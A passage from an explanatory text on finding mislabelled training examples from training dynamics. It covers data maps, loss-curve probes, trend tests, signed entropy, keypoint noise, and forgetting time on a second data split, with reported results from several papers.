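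Swayamdipta and colleagues drew maps for four text datasets using RoBERTa-large, a language model already trained on large amounts of general text. In WinoGrande, the model chooses which of two nouns fills a gap in a sentence. In SNLI and MultiNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Training took five or six epochs, so each mean and standard deviation comes from only five or six numbers. On WinoGrande, both measures still had an average correlation of at least 0.75 between runs with different random starts.

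In every map, most examples were in the easy-to-learn region. The hard-to-learn region was much sparser for WinoGrande than for SNLI, perhaps because the makers of WinoGrande had checked its labels carefully.

### Training on one region at a time

To find out what each region contributes, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained new models, each on a third of WinoGrande. They tested the models on held-out WinoGrande questions and on the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), an older set of similar questions by different writers, which makes it an out-of-distribution test. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

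| Training data | WinoGrande | WSC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| Third chosen by forgetting counts | 75.5 | 84.8 |
| Third with the lowest confidence | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Third with the highest variability | 78.7 | 87.6 |

The high-variability third was the best on both tests, and on WSC it gave higher accuracy than the full dataset. The WSC result is weak evidence by itself, because a lead of 1.6 points is about seven of the test's 424 questions.

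Results on the other datasets make chance a less likely explanation. The out-of-distribution test for QNLI was a set of 5,324 questions with misleading sentences added to the text. Training on the high-variability third of QNLI gave 83.9% accuracy on this test, compared with 81.7% for the full dataset and 78.3% for a random third. On 1,105 hand-written inference problems, training on the high-variability third of SNLI gave 63.5%, compared with 61.8% for all of SNLI. The corresponding figures for MultiNLI were 66.9% and 65.0%. In-distribution accuracy on these three datasets barely changed.

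High-variability examples alone are not enough to train a model. When Swayamdipta and colleagues kept only the 17% of WinoGrande with the highest variability, the model did no better than guessing, even after several restarts, while models trained on a random 17% did learn. Replacing a tenth of the high-variability examples with easy ones made training work, and accuracy on WinoGrande was then higher than with the random subset. Replacing too many lowered accuracy. The right mix for a small subset remains an open problem, and finding the high-variability examples requires training on the full dataset first.

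### Does low confidence mean a wrong label?

Swayamdipta and colleagues suspected that many hard-to-learn examples were mislabelled. To test this, they flipped 1% of the WinoGrande labels, about 400, and trained the model again. The flipped examples moved to much lower confidence and somewhat higher variability. A simple classifier trained to tell flipped from unflipped examples by confidence alone, using equal numbers of each, reached an F1 score of 100%. A classifier that used only variability reached 70%, little better than the 67% from flagging every example in a balanced set.

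The perfect score depends heavily on the choice of examples. The researchers flipped labels only in the easy-to-learn region, to avoid flipping any that were already wrong. WinoGrande has two options per question, so until the model starts to fit the new label, a flip changes the probability of the assigned label from $p$ to $1-p$ at every epoch. Confidence therefore changes from $\mu$ to $1-\mu$, and variability stays the same.

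An easy example with a confidence of 0.95 therefore falls to 0.05, which makes it simple to find. An example at 0.5 stays there, and a hard one at 0.3 rises to 0.7, so the wrong label makes it look easier. The test shows that confidence can expose a wrong label on an otherwise easy input, but not whether it can separate wrong labels from hard examples. The calculation also explains why variability did so badly, since a flip changes variability only once the model begins to memorise the new label.

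The researchers next applied the confidence classifier to the original labels. It flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples and about 15,000 of SNLI's 549,000. Two of the researchers then relabelled a sample of flagged and unflagged examples, without seeing the original labels or knowing which examples the classifier had flagged.

| Dataset | Flagged examples found mislabelled or ambiguous | Unflagged examples found mislabelled or ambiguous |
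|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 67% | 13% |
| SNLI | 76% | 4% |

"Ambiguous" here has its ordinary meaning, that the annotators could not settle on one label. The remaining 33% and 24% of the flagged examples had clear, correct labels. These false alarms are simply hard examples, since the model had low confidence in their labels.

A high share of problems among the flagged examples doesn't mean that the method found most of the problems, because so many examples were not flagged. If 13% of the unflagged WinoGrande examples are mislabelled or ambiguous, the classifier missed about 5,200 and found about 21. On SNLI, it would have missed about 21,000 and found about 11,000. These estimates are rough, since each sample was meant to have 50 examples, and 4% of 50 is two examples. WinoGrande had fewer than 50 flagged examples to draw from.

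Wrong labels also occur in other regions of the map. In one high-variability WinoGrande question, Kayla dated more people at once than Betty because one of them was in an exclusive relationship. The correct answer is Betty, but the label is Kayla.

Training on the lowest-confidence third of WinoGrande gave better results than training on a random third, which suggests that most of the labels in the lowest-confidence third are correct. Even if that third contained all of the roughly 5,200 doubtful examples, they would make up less than 40% of it. In a preliminary test, removing the examples flagged as noise and retraining made little difference, as expected with so few flagged.

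Low-confidence data does not always help. Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022), in *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, repeated the experiment on SNLI with a smaller model, DistilRoBERTa. Test accuracy was 58.6% after training on the lowest-confidence third, compared with 87.9% for a random third and 88.9% for the high-variability third. A mix of low-confidence and high-variability examples gave only 40.2%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. With RoBERTa-large, Swayamdipta and colleagues had reached 91.8% on SNLI's own test set with the lowest-confidence third, slightly more than with a random third.

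Bishnu and Gondoputro found several mislabelled examples in the low-confidence region and suspect that these partly caused the drop. In one pair labelled as a contradiction, one sentence describes two dogs playing in the snow and the other describes two dogs outside. But wrong labels probably don't explain the whole drop. By the estimates above, SNLI has about 33,000 mislabelled or ambiguous training examples. Even if all of them were in the lowest-confidence third, they would make up less than a fifth of it.

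The smaller model may also have had low confidence in many correctly labelled examples that contradict the simple patterns it relied on. A model trained only on these exceptions could learn the patterns backwards, as happened with Just Train Twice on flipped labels. Training settings may matter too, since Swayamdipta and colleagues tuned theirs separately for each subset and reported the best of three SNLI runs.

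High variability is useful for choosing training data, but it is a poor sign that a label is wrong or that people would find the example ambiguous. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared confidence and variability with human agreement on SNLI's development set, where five people had labelled each example. People tended to disagree about low-confidence examples, but once confidence was known, variability provided little further information.

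### Comparing a record with examples of known type

Confidence and variability do not depend on the order of the values. In the table of invented probabilities, the rare dog and the blurred dog have the same five values in a different order, so they share a point on a data map. Yet the network has learned the rare dog steadily, while its last probability for the blurred dog is about one half.

In *Metadata Archaeology*, Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) keep the order by comparing whole loss curves. They first prepare sets of 250 examples of known type, which they call probes. One set contains typical images and another atypical ones. A third contains images with random labels, and others contain images with added pixel noise or images of pure noise. The network trains on the probes along with the rest of the data.

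The method stores the loss of every example at the end of each epoch. To classify an example, it finds the 20 probes whose loss curves are closest to the example's own by Euclidean distance. It then estimates the probability of each type as that type's share of the 20 probes. If 12 are atypical images and 8 have random labels, the estimate is a 60% probability that the example is atypical and a 40% probability that it is mislabelled.

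The random-label probes resemble the threshold samples that Pleiss and colleagues use with AUM, because both show how a network learns arbitrary wrong labels. The atypical probes also show how it learns hard examples, which threshold samples do not. An image of a rare dog can therefore be hard to learn without being flagged as mislabelled, provided its curve is closer to those of other atypical images than to those of mislabelled ones.

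Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with another 250 examples of each type. It identified about 82% of them correctly when there were four types with clearly different curves. Accuracy fell to about 78% when they added randomly labelled images and images from outside the dataset's normal range, two types whose curves overlap. Both figures are far above chance, but they are averages over all types, and much of the success may come from telling typical images from pure noise.

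The atypical probes may include mislabelled images as well as hard ones. Siddiqui and colleagues chose the images with the lowest consistency scores, which estimate how well networks classify an image they have not trained on. A mislabelled image also gets a low score, because networks that have not seen it tend to predict its true class. If ImageNet's training labels are wrong nearly as often as its validation labels, many of the atypical probes are probably mislabelled, and an example that matches them could be mislabelled or hard.

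Siddiqui and colleagues looked at ordinary ImageNet images whose loss curves matched those of the random-label probes. Some had wrong labels, but in others the labelled object was hardly visible, or there were several objects that deserved different labels. A match therefore shows that the network learned an image the way it learns mislabelled ones, and a person still has to look at the image to find out why. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish two types of example with similar loss curves.

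Instead of removing suspicious examples, the method can soften their labels. The new label is a mixture of the old one, $y$, and the network's current prediction, $\hat{y}$:

$$\bar{y} = P(\text{clean})\, y + P(\text{noisy})\, \hat{y}$$

When a bird is labelled "dog" but the network currently predicts "bird", its new label depends on the 20 probe curves nearest to its own. If 15 of them belong to random-label probes, the new label is 25% "dog" and 75% "bird". The clean probes here are only a random sample of the dataset. At extremely high noise levels, this relabelling gave 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 16.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 47% and 6.5% for a method that sorts examples by fitting two distributions to their losses. At lower noise levels, its results were broadly similar to those of specialised methods.

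Siddiqui and colleagues also used the curves to look for examples that are both correct and not yet learned, which is close to the definition of a useful hard example. They score each example by

$$\frac{P(\text{clean}) + (1 - p_y)}{2}$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the assigned label. Suppose an ordinary dog has a clean probability of 1 and a $p_y$ of 0.95, so that its score is about 0.53. A bird labelled "dog" with a clean probability of 0.1 and a $p_y$ of 0.02 scores 0.54. A rare dog with a clean probability of 0.7 and a $p_y$ of 0.1 scores 0.8 and gets priority over both.

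On the web-labelled Clothing1M data, the researchers trained on only the 32 highest-scoring examples in each batch of 320, while keeping every class represented. The network learned about ten times as fast as with random selection. Selecting the examples with the highest loss worked poorly because many of them were mislabelled.

### Training a detector on the curves

Choosing the 20 nearest curves gives every epoch equal weight. Jia and colleagues instead train a neural network to learn which parts of the curve matter. Their detector, introduced in the previous section, is a small LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward from earlier steps. Because it processes the probabilities of the assigned label in order, it can treat the rare dog and the blurred dog differently.

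Jia and colleagues trained the detector on a dataset in which they had changed some labels themselves, so any labels that were already wrong counted as correct. To test how much this matters, they corrupted CIFAR-10 twice and marked only the second round of changes as wrong in the detector's training data. The detector still worked satisfactorily on another dataset as long as the first round affected no more than 20% of the labels.

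The researchers also tried a more realistic kind of noise, moving labels only within CIFAR-100's 20 groups of five similar classes. The detector was better than AUM at finding these wrong labels at every noise level they tried.

An independent test by Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, was less favourable. They trained such detectors on CIFAR data with randomly changed labels, then used them to select clean training data under other kinds of noise. On CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, a network trained on the selected data reached 47.9% accuracy, compared with 45.7% for ordinary training and 55.3% for AUM in its original form. On CIFAR-10 with the same type of noise, it reached 82.6%, slightly less than ordinary training.

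On CIFAR-10 with human labels, 40% of them wrong, the detector did better than the original AUM (84.5% against 80.7%). Its usefulness seems to depend on how closely the wrong labels it trained on resemble those it has to find. Pan and colleagues note that adapting it to a new dataset requires additional clean data.

A detector of this kind can look precise and still flag many hard examples. Suppose that 1,000 images include 100 mislabelled and 50 hard ones, and that the detector flags 95 of the mislabelled images, 25 of the hard ones and none of the rest. Its precision is 79% and its false-alarm rate over all correctly labelled images is below 3%, but removing the flagged images would discard half of the hard ones.

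### Following the direction of change

Pan and colleagues looked for correctly labelled examples with a high loss. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with human labels, 40% of them wrong, and selected images whose average loss over the first 30 epochs was above 1.2. For correctly labelled dogs in this group, the predicted probability of "dog" was low but rose faster than that of any other class. For cats labelled "dog", the probability of "cat" rose slightly faster than that of "dog".

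They attribute this to the conflicting gradients described in the first section. Early updates tend to move the model's prediction for even an unusual image towards its true class, but only weakly, so the image's loss stays high for a long time. Their method, confidence tracking, measures the direction of this movement instead of its strength.

For every class $c$ other than the assigned label $y$, the method records the gap between the two probabilities at each epoch:

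$$d_c(t) = p_y(t) - p_c(t)$$

It then applies the Mann–Kendall test, a standard test for a trend, to each series of gaps. The test compares every pair of epochs, adding one if the later gap is larger and subtracting one if it is smaller. With $n$ epochs, a positive total $S$ gives the statistic

$$Z = \frac{S-1}{\sqrt{n(n-1)(2n+5)/18}}$$

The method accepts the label if the smallest $Z$ over all the other classes exceeds 2.33, the threshold for a significance level of 1%. The assigned label must therefore gain on every other class, but how high its probability is does not matter. After 30 epochs there are 435 pairs of epochs, and a gap passes if it is larger at the later epoch in about 65% of them.

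Suppose that each image in the table of invented probabilities has only one serious rival class, so that the gap rises and falls with the probability shown. The rare dog's gap increases in all ten pairs of epochs, for a total of 10. The blurred dog's gap increases in three pairs and decreases in seven, for a total of −4. Five epochs are too few for any series to pass the test, but the totals differ for two examples that a data map cannot tell apart.

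The mislabelled bird has a total of 6 because its probability starts to rise once the network memorises the label. The direction of change is informative only before memorisation begins. Pan and colleagues therefore train on all the data for 30 epochs, then only on the examples that pass, updating the selection after every epoch. This removes many wrong labels that the network would otherwise fit.

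Confidence tracking works alongside another selection method, and the network trains on every example that either of them accepts, so confidence tracking can add examples but never remove them. One common choice for the other method fits two bell curves to the losses of all examples and keeps those that probably belong to the curve with the lower average loss. That method alone accepted 69.3% of the correctly labelled examples on CIFAR-100, averaged over four kinds of noise. Adding confidence tracking raised the share to 82.4%, and Pan and colleagues report that precision stayed about the same.

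The share of correct labels that the combined method rejected thus fell from about 31% to 18%. Since the partner already accepts most low-loss examples, the correctly labelled examples that the combined method no longer rejects are largely hard ones. Among human-labelled CIFAR-100 images, these examples were visibly more varied, with apples in different surroundings and rockets at different stages of launch.

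The gain was much smaller when confidence tracking was combined with AUM. AUM alone already accepted 84.1% of correct labels, and adding confidence tracking raised this to 85.6%. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100 in per cent. Pan and colleagues improved the version of AUM used here by repeating the selection after every epoch.

| Selection method | Uniform, 20% | Uniform, 50% | Asymmetric, 40% | Human labels, 40% |
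|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bell curves | 69.6 | 64.0 | 65.3 | 60.2 |
| With confidence tracking | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.8 | 62.7 |
| AUM | 72.5 | 64.9 | 61.3 | 61.8 |
| With confidence tracking | 72.6 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 62.1 |

For AUM, the improvement is negligible under uniform noise and largest under asymmetric noise. Pan and colleagues explain that random wrong labels do not reinforce one another, so the network learns them much later than correct ones and even a simple loss threshold works well. Under asymmetric noise, such as when most mislabelled trucks are labelled "car", the network learns the mistake sooner, and the losses of mislabelled and hard examples overlap more.

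Even with confidence tracking, the filter still flags some correctly labelled examples as mislabelled. On CIFAR-10 with its original, mostly correct labels, ordinary training reached 94.5% accuracy. Selecting examples by fitting two bell curves lowered this to 92.9%, and adding confidence tracking raised it only to 93.5%. If a dataset has few wrong labels, even the better filter may reduce accuracy.

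### Adding agreement to entropy

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, which the first section cited for the overlap in entropy between a harmless mole and a mislabelled one, proposes a way to separate such cases. The method computes the entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, at every epoch and counts it as positive if the network predicts the assigned label and as negative otherwise. It then adds up the results over all of training:

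$$\text{SEI} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t H_t, \qquad s_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the prediction matches the label} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A hard example may have negative values early in training, but later positive ones partly cancel them in its signed entropy integral (SEI), while a mislabelled example usually stays negative. The method flags every example whose SEI is below the average SEI of a set of threshold samples.

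The sign makes a large difference. On prostate tissue images, with 10% of labels changed to classes that a network tends to confuse with the true one, the F1 score was 51.8% for plain entropy, 73.2% for signed entropy and 61.3% for AUM. On skin images with the same kind of noise, SEI reached 47.8% and AUM 43.0%, so the lists from both methods contained many mistakes. SEI also outperformed AUM on real labelling errors, scoring 83.6% against 80.3% on chest X-rays and 81.4% against 74.5% on CIFAR-100 with human labels.

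It also mattered which epochs were used. On the tissue images with 50% noise, the full record of 150 epochs gave the best F1 score, 81.9%. The first 50 epochs alone gave 75.3%, while no later window of 50 epochs reached 57%, and flagging every image would have given 67%. Most of the information is evidently in the early epochs, as Pleiss and colleagues assumed when they stopped measuring AUM at the first drop in learning rate.

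The formula has a weakness that AUM does not share. If the network gives a bird labelled "dog" probabilities of 0.98 for "bird" and 0.02 for "dog", the entropy is only 0.10, so the image's score falls by just 0.10 at that epoch. The score of a rare dog given probabilities of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog" falls by 0.67. SEI therefore ranks the rare dog as more suspicious, whereas AUM ranks the bird as more suspicious, because the margins are about −0.4 for the rare dog and −3.9 for the bird. SEI probably worked well on the mislabelled medical images because they tended to keep a high entropy throughout training. It might do worse where the network gives the wrong labels very low probabilities.

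Again with 50% noise, the method wrongly flagged 13.7% of the correctly labelled benign images and between 21.6% and 25.9% of those in three grades of cancer. Benign tissue was the smallest class, so the paper concludes that the method does not remove minority patterns disproportionately.

But a small class is not necessarily a hard one. The middle grade had the most false alarms, and its images are likely to be close to the grades on both sides. The method may therefore still flag hard examples more often than easy ones, although the figures do not measure hardness directly. The paper does not cover ambiguous labels.

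### From class labels to marked positions

The same confusion arises when a label is a position instead of a class. A model that tracks body movements learns from images in which people have marked joints such as wrists and ankles. Some of these marks, called keypoints, are in the wrong place. Cardinale, Moccia and colleagues wanted to find such mistakes in videos of preterm infants, because doctors may use the infants' movements to look for early signs of neurological problems. Their earlier method used the loss of a network that predicts each joint's position, but it also flagged many correctly marked joints that were blurred or hidden from view.

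*Toward Reliable Infant Pose Estimation* (Cardinale, Moccia and colleagues, 2026) turns the task into classification. A network receives the image and the marked position, and predicts the joint and the side of the body. If someone has marked a wrist in the wrong place, the image around the mark does not fit the label "wrist".

The method then describes each loss curve by how far the loss falls and when it reaches its lowest point relative to its highest. K-means clustering uses these values to divide the keypoints into two groups, without any information about which are wrong. When the researchers displaced some keypoints at random, the timing of the joint-naming loss alone gave an average F1 score of 0.90, while the size of its fall gave 0.49. When they swapped left and right instead, the joint-naming loss didn't help, because a swapped keypoint still marks the correct type of joint, and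 the method had to rely on the loss for naming the side.

With 10% of the infant keypoints displaced, the F1 score rose from 0.56 with the earlier method to 0.91. On COCO, a much more varied collection of everyday photographs, it rose from 0.39 to only 0.51. Cardinale and colleagues then removed the flagged keypoints from the COCO data and trained a standard pose model on the rest. The table gives the model's average precision, a measure of how accurately it locates joints, on a clean test set.

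| Share of keypoints displaced | All keypoints | After removing flagged keypoints |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.633 | 0.601 |
| 20% | 0.544 | 0.618 |
| 30% | 0.542 | 0.599 |
| 40% | 0.522 | 0.573 |

Filtering helped at noise levels of 20% and above but did harm at 10%. Cardinale and colleagues attribute the harm to k-means, which tends to form groups of similar size. When few keypoints are wrong, it fills the suspicious group with correct ones, and removing those hurts the model more than removing the mistakes helps it.

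## Does training on fresh data make a model forget wrong labels first?

The scores described so far are collected while the network keeps training on every example. It eventually memorises the wrong labels, and its predictions on them are then no longer informative. Maini and colleagues make use of this memorisation by letting a network fit every label in one half of the data. They then train it further on the other half and record when it forgets each label from the first half. In their experiments, the network usually forgot random wrong labels first.

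### Learning time and forgetting time

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the training set at random into equal halves, A and B.
2. Train a network on A until it predicts the assigned label of every example.
3. Continue training the same network on B until it fits B too.
4. After every epoch of both phases, check the network's prediction for each example in A.

Let $y_i$ be the assigned label of example $i$ in A, whether right or wrong. Let $\hat y_i^{A}(t)$ be the network's prediction after $t$ epochs on A, and $\hat y_i^{A \to B}(t)$ its prediction after $t$ further epochs on B. The first-split learning time (FSLT) and the second-split forgetting time (SSFT) are

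$$\text{FSLT}_i = \min\{t^* : \hat y_i^{A}(t) = y_i \text{ for all } t \ge t^*\}$$

$$\text{SSFT}_i = \min\{t^* : \hat y_i^{A \to B}(t) \neq y_i \text{ for all } t \ge t^*\}$$

If the network still predicts the assigned label at the end of the second phase, it has not forgotten the example. In the table's invented records, 1 means the network predicted the assigned label.

| Example | Epochs on A | FSLT | Epochs on B | SSFT |
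|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | 011111 | 2 | 111111 | never |
| Bird labelled "dog" | 000011 | 5 | 100000 | 2 |
| Rare dog | 001011 | 5 | 110100 | 5 |
| Complex image, correctly labelled | 010011 | 5 | 101111 | never |

We can separate the last three examples by their forgetting times but not by their learning times. The network misclassifies the complex image at the second epoch on B, but this doesn't count as forgetting because the network later classifies the image correctly again.

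Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, had earlier trained a network further on held-out data at a reduced learning rate and scored each example by how far its prediction moved. The score was meant to measure how well the dataset represents an example, and either a wrong label or a rare input can make an example an outlier. SSFT instead records when the network stops predicting the example's given label.

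### Why a random wrong label goes first

Once training moves to B, the network gets no more updates from a bird mislabelled "dog" in A, but updates from other birds still push it away from that label. If CIFAR-10 has 10% uniform noise, B contains about 2,250 birds labelled "bird" and about 28 labelled "dog". The network soon goes back to predicting "bird" for the mislabelled image.

Few images in B resemble the rare dog, so training on B does little to reinforce or contradict its label. The network forgets the label slowly, as updates on unrelated images disturb what it had memorised. For a complex image, B contains many similar images with the same label, so the network keeps learning the patterns that classify it correctly.

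Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, found that image, speech and language models gradually forget the specifics of examples they have not seen recently. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that language models could completely forget test questions seen in training if a continuous stream of new text followed. Without such a stream, forgetting levelled off before it was complete. SSFT trains on the same half of the data many times, so if the model still remembers a wrong label, this may be why.

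### What the theory proves

Maini and colleagues prove that a simple linear model trained on dataset A and then on fresh dataset B forgets a mislabelled example before a rare one. The model has two classes, $+1$ and $-1$, and predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$. Each input has $d$ coordinates. Each group of examples has a signal of strength $\mu$ in $k$ coordinates of its own, and everything else is random noise. A contains one mislabelled example from a common group and one rare example. B has only correctly labelled examples from two common groups, and none from the rare example's group. The proof requires $d$ to be far larger than the number of examples and the training steps to be small.

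The margin in this model is the label times $w \cdot x$. After $T$ epochs on A, the mislabelled and rare examples both have a margin of roughly $\log T$. After $t$ epochs on B, the margins are roughly

$$\text{mislabelled:} \quad \log T - k\mu^2\, W(t) + \text{noise}$$

$$\text{rare:} \quad \log T + \text{noise}$$

Here $W(t)$ is the total weight that training on B has given to examples from the mislabelled example's group. Each of these shares the signal $k\mu^2$ with the mislabelled example but has the opposite label, so the mislabelled example's margin falls steadily. The rare example shares no signal with anything in B, so only noise affects its margin.

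At some point, therefore, the model has very probably dropped the wrong label but still classifies the rare example correctly. With unlimited training, it forgets the rare example too, because the noise eventually outweighs the original margin. Its prediction for the rare example is then no better than chance, while it assigns the mislabelled example its true class. Complex examples, which the theory treats as a common group with a weaker signal, remain correctly classified. The final state would group mislabelled and rare examples together, so the score has to record when the network loses a label.

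The assumption that the rare example resembles nothing in B is strong. If the example were a hairless dog that looks like a cat, the cats in B would contradict its correct label. Wrong labels on rare inputs cause the reverse problem. When Maini and colleagues put wrong labels into the rare groups of an artificial dataset, the network kept them about as long as it kept correctly labelled rare examples, because B contained almost nothing that could correct them. One would expect this limit from Feldman's argument about singletons.

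### Testing wrong labels, complexity and rarity separately

Maini and colleagues tested each kind of difficulty on real images. For wrong labels, they randomly changed 10% of the labels in both halves of CIFAR-10. The learning times of mislabelled and correctly labelled images overlapped heavily, but the network forgot the mislabelled ones quickly and never forgot a large share of the correctly labelled ones.

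The experiment on complex examples combined four MNIST digits with four CIFAR-10 classes and used only four labels, so that one label could mean both a digit and an animal. Again, 10% of the labels were changed. The network learned many of the photographs as slowly as the mislabelled images, but it forgot the mislabelled ones much sooner. This is the most direct evidence that SSFT can separate wrong labels from correctly labelled images that a network learns late.

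To test the effect of rarity, they used CIFAR-100's 20 groups of related classes as the labels. One group, for example, contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. Within each group, the five classes had about 500, 250, 125, 62 and 31 images. They varied which classes were rare and averaged the results over 20 runs. The network learned images from small classes later, but class size had little effect on when it forgot them.

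Even the smallest class has about 15 images in each half, so a rare palm still gets some support from B, while an image that is the only one of its kind gets none. The researchers first tried using natural rarity, such as photographs of buses from behind, but found no strong link between how rare a view was and how slowly the network learned it. They suspect a rare view can still be simple.

### How well it detects wrong labels

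The paper's summary gives SSFT an AUROC of 0.94 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.58 to 0.90 for scores from the first phase. But its full results include mean confidence, which reached 0.947. The table gives AUROCs when 10% of the labels are wrong. Accuracy here is the share of epochs on A in which the network predicted the assigned label. The last column combines the ranks from learning and forgetting.

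| Dataset | Learning time | Accuracy | Confidence | Forgetting count | SSFT | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.377 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| EMNIST (ten classes) | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.386 | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| Imagenette | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.947 | 0.580 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.860 | 0.300 | 0.865 | 0.926 |

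SSFT is the best single first- or second-phase score in this table only on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The combined ranking is never worse than any of the others, which suggests that forgetting provides information that learning does not. AUM, the closest alternative from ordinary training, was not among the scores compared. AUROC also averages over all correctly labelled images, most of them easy, so it gives little indication of how many hard ones a filter would discard.

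The method also worked on text. The researchers trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on one half of SST-2's film-review sentences and then on the other. They list ten sentences from the first half that the model had forgotten by the third epoch on the second, and all ten were mislabelled. "Lacks depth", for example, was labelled "positive". The list shows that the first examples a model forgets can be mislabelled, but not how many mislabelled sentences the model did not forget.

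### What happens when the forgotten examples go

Maini and colleagues removed increasing numbers of CIFAR-10 images and trained new networks on the rest. With label noise, removing the images forgotten earliest raised test accuracy, while removing those learned latest was hardly better than removing images at random. With the original labels, removing the images learned latest lowered accuracy more than random removal did, and removing those forgotten earliest lowered it less.

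For someone cleaning a dataset, this difference matters more than a few hundredths of AUROC. Many of the images that a network learns late help its accuracy, as Feldman's theory predicts. The correctly labelled images that SSFT wrongly flags seem, on average, to be ones that can be removed without reducing accuracy, although average accuracy could hide losses in small groups.

The researchers also filtered 50,000 artificial images made to resemble CIFAR-10. Removing the images the model forgot first improved accuracy on real test images by up to 10% for images from a GAN, an older kind of generator, and by less than 2% for images from a diffusion model. In this test, the second phase used clean, real photographs, so SSFT also measured how well the artificial images matched real ones.

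### Horses against the sky

In another test, Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell CIFAR-10's horses from its aeroplanes. The images it forgot earliest included aeroplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones, all of which can be correctly labelled. The network had apparently relied on the background, so horses on grass in the second half of the data contradicted what it had memorised about an aeroplane on grass.

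Early forgetting can therefore help a person who looks at the forgotten images find a shortcut that the network has learned. Deleting those images automatically would remove the examples that show the shortcut is wrong. In Waterbirds, where birds on mismatched backgrounds are the minority, this could lower worst-group accuracy. SSFT detects conflict with the patterns the network learns from the second half of the data, and a wrong label is only one possible cause of that conflict.

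### Costs and limits

One run scores only half of the data, and its network has only half to learn from at first. Scoring all the data requires a second run with the halves swapped. If each phase takes as many epochs as ordinary training, the two runs together use about as much compute as training twice on the full dataset. Averaging over several random starts uses more compute.

The learning rate in the second phase also matters. At a very low rate the network can fit B while forgetting almost nothing from A, and at a very high rate it forgets A wholesale. Maini and colleagues found that rates like those of the first phase usually worked, but for CIFAR-100 they cut the second-phase rate to a tenth. Someone with a real dataset doesn't know which labels are wrong, so can't tune the rate by AUROC. Deliberately changing a few labels, as Pleiss and colleagues do with threshold samples, might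 help.

SSFT was fairly stable across random starts, with a correlation of about 0.8, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for learning time. The correlation between two network designs was about 0.6, but it rose to about 0.85 for the images forgotten earliest. SSFT still worked with the Adam optimiser, although the network then learned mislabelled and correctly labelled images at nearly the same time.

Forgetting may be less reproducible when a network starts from pretrained parameters. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, estimated how fast such networks forgot individual images during further training. The rank correlation of these estimates between runs was 0.37 to 0.59, and between two different network designs on retinal scans it was only 0.30. However, their networks kept training on the images in question, so this is not a direct test of SSFT.

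Systematic mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose 40% of the birds in both halves are labelled "dog". B then contains 1,000 birds with that wrong label, instead of the 28 under uniform noise, so training on B should do much less to make the network forget it. Maini and colleagues changed labels only at random. A carefully checked second set would avoid this problem, but few people have one that large. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, found that wrong labels a network learns early are particularly harmful, and the mistakes it fails to forget may be among them.

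### Later uses

There are few independent comparisons of SSFT, partly because it needs extra data. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024), a benchmark of difficulty scores, left SSFT out because the method requires further training on a validation set.

*Forgetting Order of Continual Learning* (Hacohen and Tuytelaars, 2024) shows why the second dataset should contain the same classes as the first. Networks trained on half of CIFAR-100's classes and then on the other half tended to forget what they had learned slowly. Across groups of images, the correlation between learning speed and the share of networks that remembered them was 0.995. When the second dataset has only new classes, it contains no correctly labelled birds to counteract a mislabelled one, so forgetting time probably adds little information beyond learning time.

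Millunzi, Bonicelli and colleagues (2024), in *May the Forgetting Be with You*, used forgetting to clean the small store of old examples that a network revisits while it learns a series of tasks. Their method trains with the store in one epoch and without it in the next. In the epochs without it, the loss on mislabelled examples rises sharply while the loss on correctly labelled ones stays low, which lets the method tell them apart. It then restores the network to its state before the forgetting.

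On CIFAR-100 with 20% uniform noise, this method reached 44.3% accuracy, compared with 41.3% for the best competing method. When labels were changed only to those of similar classes, its accuracy was slightly lower than the best competitor's, at 41.2% against 41.7%. With an additional training step on the stored examples, it was more accurate in both cases. On food photographs from the web, which already included wrong labels, it reached 29.9% against 28.6% even without that step.

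In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) adapted SSFT to captioned pictures from the web. They trained an existing image-and-text model for five more epochs on a separate caption dataset, then removed the 10% of pairs whose picture and caption matched worst on average over those epochs. With 64 million pairs, this raised a new model's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3% to 28.2%. With a filter that hides any writing in the picture before comparing it with the caption, accuracy reached 32.5%.

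In a hand-checked sample, the adapted SSFT kept 59% of the 18 pairs whose captions were unrelated to their pictures. The outcome also depended on the second dataset. With 8 million pairs, using ImageNet itself for the extra training gave 25.3% instead of 22.3%, because the score favours examples that resemble the second dataset. The researchers rejected that option because it leaks information about the test into the choice of training data.

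## When does a model learn wrong labels early, and what does that do to these scores?

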